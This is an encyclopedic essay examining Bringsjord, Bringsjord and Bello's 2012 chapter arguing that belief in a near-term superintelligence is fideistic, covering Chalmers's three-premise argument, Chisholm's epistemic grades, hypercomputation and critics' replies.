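# The Critique "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" by Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello

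## The 2012 chapter and the argument it attacks

"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" is a philosophical essay about the forecast that computing machines vastly more intelligent than human beings will exist within a century. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote it as a chapter for Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against such forecasts. They conclude that people who believe the forecast are fideists, a term from the philosophy of religion for people who hold a belief on faith, with little or no evidence.

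Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello criticize the grounds for believing the forecast, which they label S, and leave open whether it is true. Believers are fideists, they write, "regardless of what the future holds", and their closing paragraph adds that this "in no way implies that S is false". They compare believers in S to friends who hold religious beliefs without evidence or argument; one can notice the lack without declaring the beliefs untrue. Similarly, someone who backs a horse because of a dream has no better reason for the bet if the horse wins. Whether vastly superhuman machines arrive would therefore neither refute nor vindicate the chapter. A good argument for S that believers already had in 2012 would refute it, and so would a fault in the standards by which the chapter judges belief. Evidence that has emerged since 2012 could give people better grounds for believing S today, but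 it would not improve the grounds believers had then.

### The authors and the volume

Selmer Bringsjord is a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. He took his doctorate under the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose scale of evidential strength the chapter borrows. Alexander Bringsjord, an entrepreneur, was at the Troy company Motalen in 2012 and now studies the opportunities and risks of AI at RPI's school of management, according to RPI's profile *Alexander Bringsjord*. Bello worked at the US Office of Naval Research, and the title slide of his talk *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* lists him as director of computational cognitive science and AI there.

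The elder Bringsjord personally holds a much stronger view than the chapter's thesis. According to Aarhus University's profile *Selmer Bringsjord*, he claims to have deduced from the armchair that the human mind will forever be superior to machines. The charge of fideism does not depend on that claim, although part of the case against the believers' argument draws on his earlier work about minds that compute more than any ordinary computer can.

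Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited the volume for Springer. They wanted contributors to turn talk of a singularity into a coherent and falsifiable conjecture, and they put the chapter in the part headed "Skepticism". Most of the other chapters in that part dispute facts or trends. For example, Theodore Modis argues that technological growth follows S-shaped curves that level off, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the pace of change is already slowing. Bringsjord and his co-authors instead ask what justifies believing in a singularity. Two short comments follow their chapter. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", thinks the chapter's standards are unsuited to forecasting, and Michael Anissimov objects to its assumptions about human minds.

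In their introduction, Eden and colleagues summarise the chapter as a comparison with a Christian fideism that "denies the relevance of evidence or reason". That is harsher than the chapter's own definition, under which a fideist believes despite having little or no evidence but may still think evidence is relevant. A person could fit this definition while sincerely believing that science supports him, and many of the people the chapter criticises presumably believe this.

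### What S asserts

People use "singularity" in several ways. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core sense to be an intermediate one, an intelligence explosion in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines.

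Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello define the Singularity as the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than human persons. S is the proposition that this event will happen in the near future. By "near future" they mean in less than a century, so S, as a claim made in 2012, covers the period up to about 2112. They set aside other hopes associated with the word, such as the survival of human minds outside biological bodies. They also classify the event as "wutr", their own term for things that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. The standard examples of this class are the miracles of Christian doctrine.

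This definition does not require an intelligence explosion. If human engineers built vastly superhuman machines in 2100 through slow, steady work, S would be true. An argument against an intelligence explosion therefore does not rule out S.

The authors regard a century as very generous, and they list earlier dates taken from Chalmers: 2000 for the statistician I. J. Good, 2005 to 2030 for Vinge, 2021 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 2030 for Ray Kurzweil. They present these as dates for S, but in Chalmers's text the predictions differ: Good predicts an "ultraintelligent" machine, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky a singularity, and Kurzweil human-level artificial intelligence, which is only the first step towards S.

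### The 2011 abstract

A 2011 abstract of the same title, which Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote without Bello, lacks the chapter's neutral tone about whether S is true. They described the crux of their case as destroying the abstract arguments for S and observing that facts anyone can perceive count against it, such as how easily a sharp toddler outdoes any computer at conversation. They concluded that one should not take the belief seriously unless one welcomes it as a religious view "of the lowest order".

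The printed text drops the insult. It still uses the toddler, but now only to help show that human-level machine intelligence is not evident to the senses, which is a weaker point than saying that the evidence tells against it. In 2011 a fideist was someone who believes with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. In 2012 believing with "little or no evidence" is enough, which makes the charge easier to prove but less damning. The 2012 text also adds a third property, distance in time, to the class of events that the abstract called only "weighty-and-unseen".

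Some of the older attitude survives in the body of the chapter. Bringsjord and his co-authors write that it is "looking highly unlikely" that human intelligence will produce human-level AI, and immediately concede that what they have offered "isn't much of an argument". Their official conclusion takes no side on S, so a reader can accept it without sharing their fairly clear expectation that the first step towards S will fail.

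### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument they attack goes back to Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

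Chalmers explains why the process would repeat. Suppose humans build a machine that is more intelligent than they are. It is also better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Because humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to each successor, and if each machine uses this ability, intelligence keeps rising.

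Machines could keep getting more intelligent without an intelligence explosion. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each gain is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series approaches a limit. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude this case, because each machine in the series must exceed the last by at least some fixed positive amount δ. After n steps the total gain is then at least nδ, which grows without limit. He grants that one may still doubt whether machines would keep making gains of that size, and his definitions do not settle that question.

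Good's reasoning also starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build the first one, and the longer argument supplies that reason.

### The three-premise argument in two versions

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Bringsjord and his co-authors use the same labels but define them more loosely, with AI "at the level of human persons" and AI+ "above the level of human persons". The two versions of the argument compare as follows.

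| Step | Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | There will be AI (humans create it). | There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). |
| P2 | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (AI creates it). | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
| P3 | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (AI+ creates it). | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
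| Conclusion | There will be AI++, that is, S will occur. | There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters). |

Both versions are deductively valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept that there will be superintelligence (AI++). The dispute is entirely over the premises, and Chalmers supports each of them separately. For P1 he relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that humans will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI, so, absent defeaters, there will be AI. A second argument for P1 is that evolution has already produced intelligence, by a process that people might imitate. For P2 he argues that the methods that yield AI will probably be improvable, and for P3 that gains in intelligence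 bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

None of this support appears in the 2012 chapter. Bringsjord and his co-authors quote Good's passage, list the premises, and then ask how well established they are. They also misplace Good's argument, writing that Chalmers takes it to support P2, the move from AI to AI+. In Chalmers's paper it supports the move from AI+ to AI++, which was the second premise of a two-premise version and is the third here. The mistake does little harm to their case, which rests mostly on P1, but it shows how lightly they treat the argument they chose as the main one for S.

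Their own additions about who creates what do matter, since one of their objections concerns what a process of creation can and cannot yield.

They leave out Chalmers's qualifiers. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using the capacities they have to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, as when people or the machines themselves lose interest or decide that a singularity would be bad. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would stop a singularity, because his conclusion would then mean little more than that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Without the qualifier, P1 is a stronger claim than Chalmers's, because it predicts what will happen rather than describing what humans are able to do. A war that ended computer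 science would make it false.

The chapter's version of the argument has weaker premises about timing. "There will be AI" sets no date, so the premises as stated establish at most that superintelligence will exist at some time. Its last line equates this with S, but S has a deadline of a century, so the equation does not follow unless one reads a date into every premise.

Even with his dates restored, Chalmers's conclusion differs from S. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, and that "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he treats as still roughly within centuries. Superintelligence arriving in 2250 would be consistent with his conclusion but would make S false. Bringsjord and his co-authors noticed the difference, remarking that Chalmers appears to expect S within "centuries (note the plural)", but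 they set that range aside as too wide for their purposes. They still treat his argument as the basis for belief in S, although he did not give it as an argument for S.

Chalmers's own view was closer to S than his argument's conclusion was. In 2010 he personally estimated the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He deliberately used the longer range in his argument to make its conclusion conservative.

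People who did put dates inside the century often had other reasons. Yudkowsky arrived at 2021 by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware, an estimate he later dropped, and Kurzweil based his date of 2030 on a forecast of when engineers could emulate a whole brain. In their introduction to the volume, Eden and colleagues present the advocates' case as an inductive "Argument from Acceleration": technological progress has long been speeding up, there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades, and if it does, human life will probably be radically transformed. Kurzweil dates the transformation to about 2045. This argument may well be weak, and other contributors to the volume attack it, but it includes a timetable, which the argument from Good and Chalmers lacks. Bringsjord and his co-authors do not examine the Argument from Acceleration beyond noting, with Chalmers,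 that faster hardware is not the same as greater intelligence.

### Turing machines

The most technical part of the case against P1 uses the idea of a Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936 to define exactly what it means to follow a step-by-step procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. One simple machine has two states. In the first, it leaves a blank square blank, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes a 1, moves right and switches back, so it prints alternating blanks and 1s for ever. Machines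 with longer tables can add numbers, and with enough rules they can do anything that an ordinary computer program does.

Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. Turing machines have unlimited tape and time, so more memory or a faster processor will not help with a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Turing proved that one such problem is deciding, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hypercomputation is information processing that could compute what no Turing machine can. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello ask their readers to suppose that human minds do this and that the machines people build do not.

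## The three standards for belief, and whether they sort believers correctly

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello set out rules for believing in momentous things that nobody has seen before they examine the premises about machines. The rules cover every event of the kind they call wutr, so one can test them on events unrelated to machines.

### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello call an event temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their examples include the Resurrection, the American Revolutionary War, the Second Coming, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians. They define the other two properties only loosely. An event is weighty if rational people would significantly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it had happened or was coming. It is unseen if it involves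 beings that are still invisible. Past events such as the Resurrection also count as unseen for people born long afterwards.

S has all three properties, since nobody has yet seen a vastly superhuman machine and the people who expect one are already thinking about how to prepare. The authors compare The Singularity with miracles only on these three properties, and write that they are "in no way saying that The Singularity is supernatural in nature".

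The class of wutr propositions is wide. The American Revolutionary War appears in the chapter only as an example of something temporally removed, but the war was also weighty, and nobody alive today saw it. A sensible rule for such propositions therefore has to allow people to believe that the war took place.

### Chisholm's scale and the three standards

Chisholm graded propositions by how reasonable it is for a person to believe them. Bringsjord and his co-authors use nine grades, from "certainly false" to "certain". The middle grade is "counterbalanced", for a proposition that a purely rational person would bet neither for nor against. Four negative grades are below it and four positive ones are above it. Three of the positive grades correspond to a form of rationalism.

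| Grade | Example | Form of rationalism that requires premises of at least this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" | Strong |
| Evident | There is a coffee cup in front of me (believed by a healthy, sober person who is looking at it) | Moderate |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Jones is guilty of murder (as a US jury must find before it convicts him) | None |
| Probable | The Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now | Weak |

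The example of the Pope comes from Chisholm, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains it. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so believing that he will be there is more reasonable than believing that he will not. Withholding judgement is more reasonable still, because many things could take him elsewhere. In his 1977 book, Chisholm called this lowest positive grade "having some presumption in its favor". He thought believing a proposition was more reasonable than withholding judgement on it only if the proposition was at least "beyond reasonable doubt".

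Rationalism, as the chapter defines it, requires anyone who believes a wutr proposition to have a formally valid deductive argument for it, with premises that are at least probable. Empiricism requires a believer whose senses work normally to perceive the being or event directly, and allows valid deduction to extend what that person perceives. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe a wutr proposition despite having little or no evidence for it, which the chapter restates as every argument for the proposition containing at least one claim that is counterbalanced or worse. The boldest fideists believe contradictions. The chapter's example is Kierkegaard, who on the chapter's reading urged belief that Abraham was obliged both to kill Isaac and not to kill him. The most timid fideists rely on an argument with a premise that is merely counterbalanced.

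Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello say they hold strong rationalism, which is a very severe rule. Nobody can prove, using only premises that are certain, that the American Revolutionary War took place, because documents can be forged and historians can be wrong. A strong rationalist therefore ought not to believe that it did. Their case against S does not depend on this rule, because they also test S against the weak form.

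Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's main argument is by elimination. They hold that belief in a wutr proposition must conform to one of the three standards. They take the three-premise argument from AI to AI++ as the main serious argument for S and conclude that it satisfies neither rationalism nor empiricism, which leaves fideism. But by their own restatement, fideism requires a weak claim in every argument for the proposition, and they examine only one argument in detail.

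### A predicted eclipse

Suppose astronomers predict that a total solar eclipse will be visible from Cairo in fifty years. Nobody can perceive it now, so belief in it fails the empiricist standard. Belief in any other future event fails for the same reason, so failing this standard doesn't count against S in particular.

The astronomers have a deductive argument. The Earth and the Moon have certain positions and speeds today; they will go on obeying the known laws of motion; and if both of these are true, the Moon's shadow will cross Cairo on the day in question. The argument is valid, but nobody can prove or perceive that the laws will hold for another fifty years. We expect them to because they have held so far. The philosopher John Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, points out that such inductive reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new evidence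 may overturn an earlier generalisation. The premise about the laws is therefore neither certain nor evident, and the prediction fails strong and moderate rationalism. It easily passes weak rationalism, because the premise is at least probable. An eclipse is not weighty in the chapter's sense, but the reasoning would be the same for an asteroid on course to hit the Earth.

Weak rationalism is thus the only one of these standards that astronomers could accept, and it allows premises that rest on induction. That makes the demand for deduction easy to meet. Someone who believes S because computers have improved for decades can add the premise that if computers have improved for decades, they will surpass people by 2112. The argument is then valid, and the remaining dispute is over whether the added premise is probable. Similarly, the verdict on the three-premise argument depends on whether P1,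 P2 and P3 are probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors think they are not, partly because they found no believer who could explain how AI+ would differ from human intelligence, and partly because the machines of 2012 performed poorly.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello call weak rationalism the believer's "last possible escape from fideism", and remark that they have not seen such humility among people who proclaim the arrival of superintelligent machines. But Chalmers, whose paper they discuss, shows some of this humility when he puts the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at only somewhat better than even. In his later reply to critics, he allows about a century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for embodiment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" that are not science but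 are still reasonable. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello do recognise such modest arguments in religion, citing Richard Swinburne, who argues only that God's existence is more probable than not, as an example of weak rationalism.

Elsewhere in Eden and colleagues' volume, the same three authors comment on a chapter by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. They call people who expect the Singularity "irrational fideists" and ask three times whether its arrival, or that of human-level AI, follows from things such as faster computers and past breakthroughs. Each time they answer no. That test is stricter than weak rationalism, and belief in the eclipse would fail it too, since no future eclipse follows from the record of past ones.

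### Misjudging the evidence

Normal_Anomaly, a reader of the 2011 abstract, raised a different objection on the internet forum LessWrong, in a comment under jfm's 2011 post *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. The commenter argued that a fideist thinks he has no evidence and needs none, whereas most of the forum's believers in the Singularity thought they needed evidence and had it. Normal_Anomaly wrote that "the worst they can be is wrong" if they have misjudged that evidence.

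The chapter is open to this objection because it defines fideism as a view about what one ought to believe. Percival Lowell thought he saw canals on Mars through his telescope and concluded that Martians had dug them. He badly misjudged his evidence, but he did not hold that people ought to believe in Martians without evidence.

Bringsjord and his co-authors could answer with their restatement of fideism, which concerns the quality of the available arguments and ignores what the believer thinks of them. They could say that they classify people by what their beliefs rest on, so someone who sincerely professes to follow the evidence can still be a fideist if he has almost none for what he believes. The 2012 wording, "little or no evidence", supports this answer because it covers believers who overrate the little evidence they have.

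If weak premises are enough to make someone a fideist, as this answer implies, then Lowell was one, and the word no longer distinguishes faith from error. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello also apply this test inconsistently. They class William Paley's eighteenth-century defence of the Christian miracles as rationalist without asking whether its premises are probable. If offering an argument of the right kind makes Paley a rationalist, it should make Chalmers one too.

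Chisholm's scale also makes it hard to judge believers as a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his grades measure how reasonable a proposition is for a particular person at a particular time, given the evidence available to that person. A student in 2012 who had heard several competent researchers predict human-level AI had some reason to think P1 probable, even if a logician who knew the counterarguments did not. Judging the published argument therefore does not settle how reasonable the belief is for each believer.

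A better way to tell a fideist from a mistaken believer would be to ask what a believer would do if he came to think his evidence was poor. The mistaken believer would give up the belief or hold it less firmly, and the fideist would keep it. Some believers in S would probably keep it, but the chapter offers no evidence about how many.

### Three probable premises

Weak rationalism is also too lenient in one respect. Suppose that P1, AI+ given AI, and AI++ given AI+ each have a probability of 0.7. Each premise is then probable, so weak rationalism permits belief in the conclusion. But the probability of all three being true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Each would need a probability of about 0.8 for all three together to be more likely than not.

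Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello do not mention this, and a principle they state in a footnote obscures it. Their "weakest-link principle" holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest inferential link, which would give the argument above a strength of 0.7. The principle is wrong as a measure of an argument's strength, but it is correct as an upper limit, because several premises together cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The upper limit is all they need for their claim that relying on a counterbalanced premise is wishful thinking.

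Pollock defends a version of the principle and rejects using probabilities to calculate an argument's strength. If a hundred independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.37. Yet an engineer is willing to use a hundred measurements to work out the size of a girder for a bridge. Pollock concludes that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise, however many premises it has.

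The example is less convincing than it looks, because an engineer allows a margin for error and the bridge will stand even if a few measurements are slightly off. The three-premise argument has no such margin, since it fails if any one step fails. Pollock's view has also found limited support. Verheij observes in *Arguments and Their Strength* that researchers have widely adopted Pollock's other ideas about reasons, but less so his rejection of probability, and tries to address his concerns within standard probability theory.

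Bringsjord and his co-authors could therefore have granted that all three premises are probable and still denied that the argument makes S probable. That case would have been easier to make than the one they chose, and it would have required believers to say how probable each premise is instead of just calling it "probable".

Probabilities can also help the believer. If two independent routes to human-level AI each have a 0.4 chance of success, an argument that relies on either route alone has a premise that is probably false, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.64. Chalmers supports P1 by two routes, brain emulation and artificial evolution. They are not fully independent, since a nuclear war would probably close both, so the gain from combining them would be smaller. Even so, showing that each route will probably fail is not enough to show that P1 is improbable.

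### Vinge on planning without proof

In his reply in Eden and colleagues' volume, Vinge says he is not surprised that pure rationalism is useless for discussing the Singularity, because it is "not much use outside of mathematics". He thinks scientists do better to combine reasoning with well-planned observations and experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. People who discuss future progress in science and engineering can rarely do even that, so they have to consider a variety of scenarios and then watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that can guide further plans.

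This is a good objection to strong rationalism, which would rule out nearly everything that planners think about the future. It has less force against weak rationalism, which can accept a symptom as support for a premise because the symptom raises the probability of some scenario. Planners also don't have to believe any of the scenarios. A city may prepare for a flood and a drought in the same decade without expecting either.

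Vinge also accepts part of the charge. He writes that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic", and he thinks that is fine. Without some fideism among entrepreneurs, he argues, there would be fewer failures, but society would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. He may well be right, but an entrepreneur's unfounded confidence can benefit society without being any better supported by evidence. Bringsjord and his co-authors could therefore agree with Vinge here without changing their conclusion.

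### Taking S seriously without believing it

Much of the work on superintelligent machines requires no belief in S. Chalmers, replying to critics who thought other subjects mattered more, wrote that if there is "even a 1% chance" of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He granted that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge this without first thinking about it a good deal.

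Someone who gives S a probability of 1% thinks it is almost certainly false. He can still study it, for the same reason that people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. The charge of fideism does not apply to him, because he does not believe S. Bringsjord and his co-authors do not clearly separate believing S from studying it when they show that S is weighty. They observe that people who expect the Singularity often consider how to prepare for it, and give Chalmers's paper as an example of "such level-headed cerebration". But someone who thinks S is unlikely might consider the same preparations.

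Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello come closest to the subject in a footnote on Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Someone who accepts the wager may decide to believe even if the evidence is evenly balanced. They describe this as fideism "forced" by decision theory and set it aside. Chalmers also weighs a probability against what is at stake, but his argument doesn't require infinite stakes, and he recommends research rather than belief.

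## Do the premises fail on logical grounds?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello give two arguments against the premises that do not depend on what computers could do in 2012. In the first, they start by supposing that human minds can compute more than any Turing machine can. In the second, they argue that nobody is entitled to predict machines above the human level without saying how they would get there.

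### Minds that compute more than Turing machines

"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", a chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume, supposes that human persons are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines, that AI works at the level of Turing machines, and that a Turing machine could carry out the process by which people create AI. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello say it is easy to prove from these premises that AI will never reach the human level, and they leave the proof to the reader.

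Their example of a more powerful machine is the infinite-time Turing machine, which the logicians Hamkins and Lewis describe in *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000). It has the same parts as an ordinary Turing machine, but it can carry on after infinitely many steps. After steps 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, it enters a special "limit" state with its head back on the first square. Each square holds a 0 or a 1. A square that has settled on one value keeps it, and a square that has gone on changing for ever gets a 1. The machine then continues from there. If the first step took half a second, the next a quarter of a second, and so on, all the steps before the limit state would be over within one second.

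Such a machine can solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. For example, a program might search for a prime number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 larger than 65,537 and stop only if it finds one. The infinite-time machine runs this program step by step and outputs "yes" if the program stops. If the machine reaches the limit state, the program has gone through every finite step without stopping, so the machine outputs "no".

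No ordinary Turing machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose one could, and call it H. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. The program q loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When q is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist. Hamkins shows by the same reasoning in *Infinite Time Turing Machines: Supertask Computation* that infinite-time machines cannot solve the halting problem for infinite-time machines.

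The missing proof is now short. If people are infinite-time machines and AI works at the level of Turing machines, then people can solve the halting problem and AI cannot, so AI falls short of people. The proof doesn't use the third supposition, but it does assume that a machine reaches the human level only if it can compute everything that people can. Bringsjord and his co-authors leave that assumption unstated.

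Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello use this result to show that P1 is not certain, because someone can deny it without contradicting logic or mathematics. That is correct, but no forecast is certain in this sense, including the predicted eclipse in Cairo, so they did not need infinite-time machines to make the point.

### Reasonable doubt

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello then say that the same reasoning shows P1 is not beyond reasonable doubt, and they call their explanation "water-tight". But a consistent story is not enough to create reasonable doubt. It is consistent to suppose that a defendant has an unknown twin who committed the murder, but a jury will still convict him unless it has some reason to believe in the twin. The argument therefore works only if hypercomputing minds are a live possibility. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello hold that they are, because it is not beyond reasonable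 doubt that people who believe in such minds are wrong. They cite Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen's book *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More* (2003) and a short paper that Bringsjord co-wrote the same year, but do not repeat the arguments.

The example of infinite-time machines makes the possibility look remote. Hamkins and Lewis prove that such a machine could decide the truth of any statement of arithmetic, essentially by trying all the numbers. Mathematicians plainly cannot do this, since they have worked on some questions about prime numbers for centuries. Bringsjord could fairly answer that people also fall short of Turing machines, because nobody has unlimited paper and time. But we can watch a person carry out the first thousand steps of a calculation, and nobody has watched a person finish infinitely many. Hamkins and Lewis say that they are interested in what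 is mathematically possible, not physically possible. They do mention models in general relativity in which one observer apparently learns the result of another's endless computation, but these models are not about brains.

A better-known argument for hypercomputing minds starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Some philosophers infer that human minds are not such systems, because people can see that the unproved statement is true. The usual answer is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and they may not know that about a system complex enough to describe their own reasoning. Chalmers, who thinks Gödelian arguments fail, notes that Bringsjord has used them elsewhere.

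The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022) makes a more general argument in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft written as the "yes" half of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "no". Rapaport holds that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Mathematicians accept the proof that the halting problem is not computable, but no such proof about cognition has gained comparable acceptance. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed, which is weaker than saying that it will. This is a good reply to Bringsjord's claim to have deduced from the armchair that human minds will always be superior. It is less effective against the 2012 chapter, because a doubt can be reasonable without a proof.

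Anissimov, in his comment in Eden and colleagues' volume, complains that he cannot tell on what basis the authors claim that people are more powerful than Turing machines. His complaint does not apply to the first step, where they only suppose this, but it becomes relevant once they need it to be a serious possibility. He argues that decades of evidence from cognitive science, together with a preference for simple explanations, favour seeing the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. Working in parallel only makes a machine faster. He also compares belief in hypercomputing minds to older beliefs in human uniqueness that science has abandoned, such as the idea that humans are separate from the animal kingdom.

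Anissimov's most direct argument uses the Church–Turing thesis, but the thesis concerns only what step-by-step procedures can compute and does not imply that all thinking follows such procedures. He therefore adds the premise that intelligence is a collection of "fuzzy algorithms", and supports it by saying that cognitive scientists almost universally accept it. A believer in hypercomputing minds rejects this premise. Still, if most people who study thinking accept it, that is some evidence for it, and therefore a reason to consider hypercomputing minds unlikely, though it does not rule them out.

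Suppose a reader allows a 10% chance that minds hypercompute and machines never will. Bringsjord and his co-authors could then fairly say that P1 is not beyond reasonable doubt. But P1 could still have a probability as high as 90%, and weak rationalism requires only that it be probable. To defeat P1 by that standard, they would need that scenario to be about as likely as not, and they don't claim that it is.

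### The other two premises and the companion paper

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello add that the same reasoning shows P2 and P3 are not beyond reasonable doubt either, but it doesn't if the two premises are read as plain conditionals. P2 is the claim that if there is AI, there will be AI+. A plain conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "If it rains, they will cancel the match" isn't false on a dry day. In the supposed case AI never arrives, so P2 isn't false, and P3 isn't false either because AI+ never arrives. To cast doubt on P2, they would have to describe a case in which AI exists but never leads to AI+. People might, for instance, build AI by a method that nobody can improve, but such a case doesn't require hypercomputing minds.

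Selmer Bringsjord makes a more suitable argument in a companion paper, "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012; listed in RAIR Lab, 2022), a reply to Chalmers's 2010 article. According to Chalmers, its main argument is that a machine at the Turing level can never create one above that level. If ordinary AI starts at the Turing level and each machine creates the next, the whole series stays there. Bringsjord concludes that the series never reaches AI++, so one of the three premises must be false. His secondary argument, which also appears in the chapter, is that people are above the Turing level and AI cannot be.

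The most damaging of Chalmers's four replies is that computational class does not determine intelligence. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice and apes, despite the enormous differences in intelligence among them. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the range, so AI++ could be far above Einstein without leaving the Turing level. This also weakens the chapter's argument about P1. Even if people could solve the halting problem and machines could not, the machines might be far better at physics, medicine and the design of other machines. Most of us would then call them more intelligent than people, except at solving the halting problem.

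Chalmers also argues that a Turing-level machine might be able to create a more powerful one. The mathematics rules this out only for a machine limited to its own resources and to digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI with instruments might discover one and send a factory ordinary instructions for building a device that uses it.

His other two replies concern human minds. He sees little reason to place people above the Turing level, and says that Bringsjord gives no argument for doing so in the companion paper. He adds that if people are above it and are natural systems, some natural process must make this possible, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine. This is a strong objection to the chapter too, because its authors simply assume that AI stays at the Turing level while people do not.

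Bringsjord could reply that people are not entirely natural systems. RAIR Lab lists his 2010 paper "The Hypercomputational Case for Substance Dualism" (substance dualism is the view that the mind is something non-physical). But the doubt about P1 would then depend on dualism as well as hypercomputation, and fewer readers would find it reasonable. Bringsjord may not think machines must stay at the Turing level, since the same list includes a 2013 paper he co-wrote on "small steps toward hypercomputation" through machine proofs.

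### The unexplained difference

Bringsjord and his co-authors' second argument concerns what believers know. They say that anyone who defends the three premises as probable is claiming to know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive, a claim they label P4. (P4 does not strictly follow, since probable premises can lead to an improbable conclusion, but anyone who believes S does expect such machines.) They hold that a person who knows P4 must also know what the difference between human intelligence and AI+ consists in. They searched believers' writings for an account of this difference and "have come up utterly empty". They conclude that believers have no right to assert P4.

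They want an account that states the difference between people and AI+ in terms of the functions each can compute. Greater speed does not count, and they illustrate this with chess. One known method for playing perfectly is to work through every possible continuation to the end of the game, then reason backwards to find the best move. Chess has far too many continuations for any real computer to do this. If aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to use the method, the authors would not be very impressed, and would not call the aliens ultraintelligent. Selmer Bringsjord still took this view ten years later. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he attributed predictions based on speed to "some kind of hardware fetish", because the hard part is finding the process that the hardware should run.

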